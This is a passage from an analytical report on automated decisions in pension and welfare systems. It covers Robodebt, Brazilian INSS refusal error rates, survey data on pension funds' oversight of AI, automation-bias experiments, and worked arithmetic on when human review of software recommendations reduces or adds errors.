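Software can also apply a rule exactly as designed and still be wrong every time, because the rule is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example, although it concerned welfare debts, not pension awards. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported while on welfare with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person hadn't supplied better evidence, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student received a benefit and earned nothing for half the year, then earned A$26,000 in a job during the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the government would treat her as having concealed A$13,000 while on the benefit and demand money back.

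Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the average as proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. It did this to hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk who checked the arithmetic would have approved the debt, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method in 2014, before the scheme began. People had found the error in time, but they needed the power to stop the scheme, which reviewing one debt at a time would not have given them.

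### What each view can claim

LACERA and others who want people to decide can point out that staff handled all 15 claims in which INSS reversed an automatic refusal. They can also argue that a person is more likely to read an attached document or ask about a strange answer. But the Brazilian figures don't show that people refuse claims more accurately in general. Staff got 13.2% of their refusals wrong, so involving a person is a weak guarantee of accuracy. A board that requires a person for every claim still has to give that person enough time and find out how often they are wrong.

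The evidence better supports the view that only decisions needing judgement require a person. In INSS's sample, 77% of the refused survivors' claims were refused because answers conflicted with other information. The auditors attribute the high rate to the software's reliance on what claimants say about their relationships, which it doesn't check against government records. They found conflicting information in only 15% of the refused old-age claims, where the software relies more on the register.

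But the retirement pensions with missing years are a problem for this view, because an old-age pension is supposed to be routine. Its supporters can answer that a claim stops being routine once four years of work are in doubt, and that software should then pass it to a person or at least ask the claimant. That seems right, but software would then finish fewer claims alone and save less time.

People who want AI to gain authority as it proves reliable can fairly argue that software shouldn't have to be perfect when the staff it replaces make so many mistakes. But INSS didn't require evidence that its software was reliable before letting it decide claims. It set a target for the share of decisions made automatically, and its only performance indicator counted these decisions without distinguishing grants from refusals. A pilot programme to check their quality began in 2025 but had produced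 no results by the time INSS's auditors finished their tests.

A fairer test would have staff and software decide the same claims independently. A panel with access to payslips and other documents would then determine the correct result, including the amount. If the true error rates were 13.2% and 10.94%, INSS would need roughly 1,700 refusals each from staff and software for the gap to reach two standard errors. That is a lot of files for a panel to read, but the software closed almost as many claims every day in the first half of 2025.

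## Whether human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch

In Brazil, staff and software each got more than a tenth of their refusals wrong, so a pension system might prefer to have one check the other rather than choose between them. LACERA and Tampa already rely on staff to check what AI produces. But human review protects members only if reviewers notice mistakes. Reiser and Dugan, two lawyers who advise pension funds, ask who would catch an AI's mistake in calculating a benefit. Most funds would probably say their staff would.

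### What pension funds say they check

NCPERS's *AI Adoption and Strategy in Public Pension Administration* gives preliminary results from a 2026 survey of 33 senior people at public pension funds. Among those whose funds use AI, 96% said decisions were driven primarily by human judgement. Half said AI's output was one input among several, and another 46% said AI only surfaced information. 69% said people review AI outputs before acting on them, and 27% said they had no formal oversight.

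The percentages for controls fit 26 answers, which would mean that 18 people reported reviewing outputs and 7 had no formal oversight. Even if those 26 were a random sample of funds, the true share that review outputs could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. But the respondents chose to answer a survey about AI, so they may have thought about it more than most.

If the same 26 people also answered the question about judgement, 25 of them called human judgement primary, including at least six of the seven with no formal oversight. Those without formal oversight could be right, because funds mostly use AI for drafts and summaries, and an employee who asks it to shorten an email will usually read the result. But their answer is weak evidence that anyone would spot a wrong figure.

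Few funds test the tools themselves. Independent validation and regular audits of AI models were the least common controls, and 63% of respondents said a lack of in-house expertise to evaluate or oversee AI was a barrier to using more of it. NCPERS's Eckel told Chief Investment Officer's *U.S. Public Pension Funds Consider AI for Productivity Uses* that fund teams "seem to know what they don't know", which is reassuring but doesn't correct the tools' errors. A reviewer may notice that one letter gives the wrong retirement date, but someone has to check a few hundred letters to learn that the tool gets the date wrong in, say, 4% of them.

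### Automation bias

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate.

The experiment closest to pension work tested caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps, an American benefit for low-income households. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 of them from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules in California, on topics where government eligibility workers often make mistakes. Of the 125, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each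 question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right, while those with suggestions averaged 70%. So the chatbot helped overall, but not when it was wrong. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the results were:

| What the caseworker saw | Right answers, all 35 questions | Right answers, easy questions |
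|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38% | 75% |
| A right suggestion | 73% | 85% |
| A wrong suggestion | 19% | 30% |

Only four of the questions were easy, but the drop from 75% to 30% is large. Many caseworkers who would have known the answer apparently abandoned it when the chatbot disagreed.

They also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, when copying its suggestions would have given them 100%. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

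A disability examiner should do better than these caseworkers, because an examiner knows one scheme well and has the claimant's file. The caseworkers advise people on a dozen or more programmes and don't decide claims. They typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, and 37% of them failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. But Gosciak and colleagues kept those people in the main results because they thought caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention in their jobs. A pension examiner with a long queue might be no more attentive than they were.

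Reviewers can override a system often without correcting its errors. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, so they rejected it often, but no more often when it discriminated.

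Discrimination is hard for reviewers to catch partly because it is a pattern across many cases. A bank employee who sees that the system refused a woman's loan application can't tell whether it would have approved the same application from a man. Similarly, a pension examiner who reviews one file at a time doesn't see the totals she would need to tell whether a model refuses too many claims from people with back injuries. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), reporting on the experiment by Commission researchers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

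People may trust rules-based software even more readily, because it seems only to apply the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses Avola, a tool that supports Dutch decisions on benefits. Citizens can read in a public register of algorithms that caseworkers make the final decision, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". The paper identifies overreliance as a risk but doesn't measure how often it happens. A clerk might, for example, approve the $51,300 pension because the calculator had always used the right factor before.

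### When review adds errors

Reviewers who miss some errors can still be worth having, but they also overturn some correct recommendations. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations on benefit claims and 300 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of these but also overturn 1% of the 9,700 correct ones, they leave 150 errors and add 97. The total is 247, somewhat fewer than the 300 without review.

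If reviewers overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, they add 194 errors. This brings the total to 344, which is more than there would have been without review.

| Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Correct ones overturned | Errors missed | Errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 | 97 | 247 |
| 300 | 2% | 150 | 194 | 344 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 99 | 149 |

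Review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they add. In this case they correct 150, so review helps only if they overturn fewer than 150 of the 9,700 correct recommendations, or about 1.5%.

The margin shrinks as the software improves. If only 100 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch half of them do more harm than good once they overturn more than 0.5% of the correct ones. The last row shows that the same reviewers who improved the old system's results would worsen those of the better system. The margin is much larger in Brazil, where about 109 in every 1,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewers who caught half of those could wrongly reverse about 6% of the correct refusals before they did more harm than good.

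The totals count all errors equally, but a board may not want to. Suppose all 10,000 recommendations are refusals. Reviewers still cut the number of people wrongly refused a pension from 300 to 150. The 194 errors they add, by overturning 2% of the correct refusals, give pensions to people who don't qualify. That costs the fund money, but a board might accept it to protect claimants who would otherwise lose their income. If the recommendations were to grant pensions, the same mistakes would deny pensions to 194 people entitled to them. A board could therefore let one reviewer reverse a refusal but require two to reverse a grant.

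### Green's argument against human-oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a law requiring human review may reassure members without protecting them if review can leave more errors than it removes. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, while others told officials to use their discretion or required their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and that the research shows they mostly can't.

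On his account, the rules also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because it can promise critics that a person will check the results. When the system fails, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. NCPERS asked funds what would happen if someone discovered a significant AI error in a fraud flag, an actuarial result or a message to a member. Only a few described a formal procedure for reporting it to someone senior. The most common answer was that the employee who used the tool was accountable.

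Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency would need approval. A pension board could do this at an ordinary public meeting by asking for the results of a trial in which staff reviewed claims with known errors.

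Not all the evidence is against reviewers, as Green acknowledges. He cites work by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff screening calls about possible child abuse were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a later field experiment in child protection. In it, social workers chose not to investigate some children with a score of 20 (high risk). These children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when the workers couldn't see the algorithm's score, but only 0.1 more when they could. Seeing the score apparently made the workers better at choosing which high-scoring cases they could safely leave alone.

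The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the social workers had relied slightly more on the score and investigated more of the children it marked as high risk, and found no significant benefit. This counts against the idea that human involvement only makes decisions worse. But the social workers were using the score to make a decision. The experiment doesn't show that they would have been as good at checking finished decisions, which is what many pension staff would do under a rule like Tampa's.

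Reviewers' workplaces also affect whether they catch errors. *How Context Matters* examines a Polish algorithm that sorted unemployed people into groups, and argues that research has focused too much on caseworkers' cognitive limits. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also affect how well caseworkers can oversee a system. Managers can change some of these. If a clerk approves everything because her manager penalises delays, more training about automation bias won't help much.

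Green's proposal also leaves a gap. A board that approves a system in January can't know that in June an employer will report a worker's pay as €2,400 instead of €4,200. Evidence from before launch is a good reason to trust the system in general, but even if the software passed every test, the worker still needs someone to look at her record and a way to get her pension corrected.

### What would make review effective

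Reviewers need enough time to find errors. Hindi reports in *Green* (2025) that the Financial Times quoted Green as saying human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Reviewing 10,000 recommendations for five minutes each takes 833 hours, which is enough time to review 2,500 for 20 minutes each. Suppose the pension system can identify 2,500 doubtful recommendations that contain 225 of the 300 errors, and reviewers with 20 minutes per case catch 80% of those. They would miss 120 errors, including the 75 in recommendations they never saw. If they also overturned 1% of the correct recommendations they reviewed, they would add about 23 errors, for a total of 143 instead of 247.

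This depends on picking the right 2,500 recommendations to review. CPP Investments tried something similar by sending a person any finding that its AI rated below 70% confidence. A pension system would also have to review some of the recommendations that looked safe, or it wouldn't know which errors its selection missed.

Reviewers also need the original file, because a summary may leave out evidence such as the surgeon's letter in the mechanic's case. Ideally they would write down a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes a simulation of welfare decisions, with AI models as the reviewers, that compared forming a view before and after seeing the recommendation. In routine cases, the share of errors the models corrected was 17 to 43 percentage points lower when they saw the recommendation first. The paper warns against treating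 these figures as estimates of human behaviour, but a pension system could run the same comparison with its own staff in a few weeks.

A reviewer must be able to overrule the software without suffering for it. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will later prove right. A tired examiner also has a reason to agree with the software if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation. The system could require two sentences of explanation in either case.

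Having a second person check reversals would prevent many of the errors that reviewers add. In the example with 344 errors, reviewers overturned 150 wrong recommendations and 194 correct ones. If the second person stopped three quarters of the mistaken reversals and a tenth of the good ones, the number of errors would fall to about 214. But reviewers might then learn to avoid the extra scrutiny by agreeing with the software. To prevent this, the second person should also check a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers approved.

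None of this shows how many errors reviewers catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations must keep assessing how well human control works, because failed oversight can make things worse for the people affected. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS has published a checklist to help organisations do this.

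The quickest direct test is to plant errors. Staff could copy old files, change a date or remove a letter, and put the copies in the reviewers' queue, marked so that no decision reaches a member. Searching approved cases for missed errors takes longer. In the example with 247 errors, reviewers approve 9,753 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong, so an auditor would read about 65 files for each error found. If staff plant 50 errors and reviewers catch 25, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36% and 64%. That range is narrow enough for a board to judge whether review is working or is mostly a formality.

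Pension systems could also publish how often reviewers overturn the software's recommendations. If tests show that 3% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers overturn almost none, the reviewers probably aren't reading the files. A higher rate isn't always better, though. Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong recommendations. If they also overturn 1% of the correct ones, the published rate is about 2.5%. If they overturn 2% of the correct ones, the rate rises to about 3.4% and they appear more diligent, but they now introduce more errors than they correct. The published figures therefore need to include how many of the reversals a second check confirmed.

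A member who appeals should get a different reviewer, because the original one would be judging her own work. Suppose the 150 errors that reviewers missed are all wrongful refusals, 60 of the claimants appeal, and the new reviewer corrects 80% of those cases. Then 48 people get their pensions and 102 still do not. Appeals help even less when members' pensions are slightly too small, because they may never notice the error.
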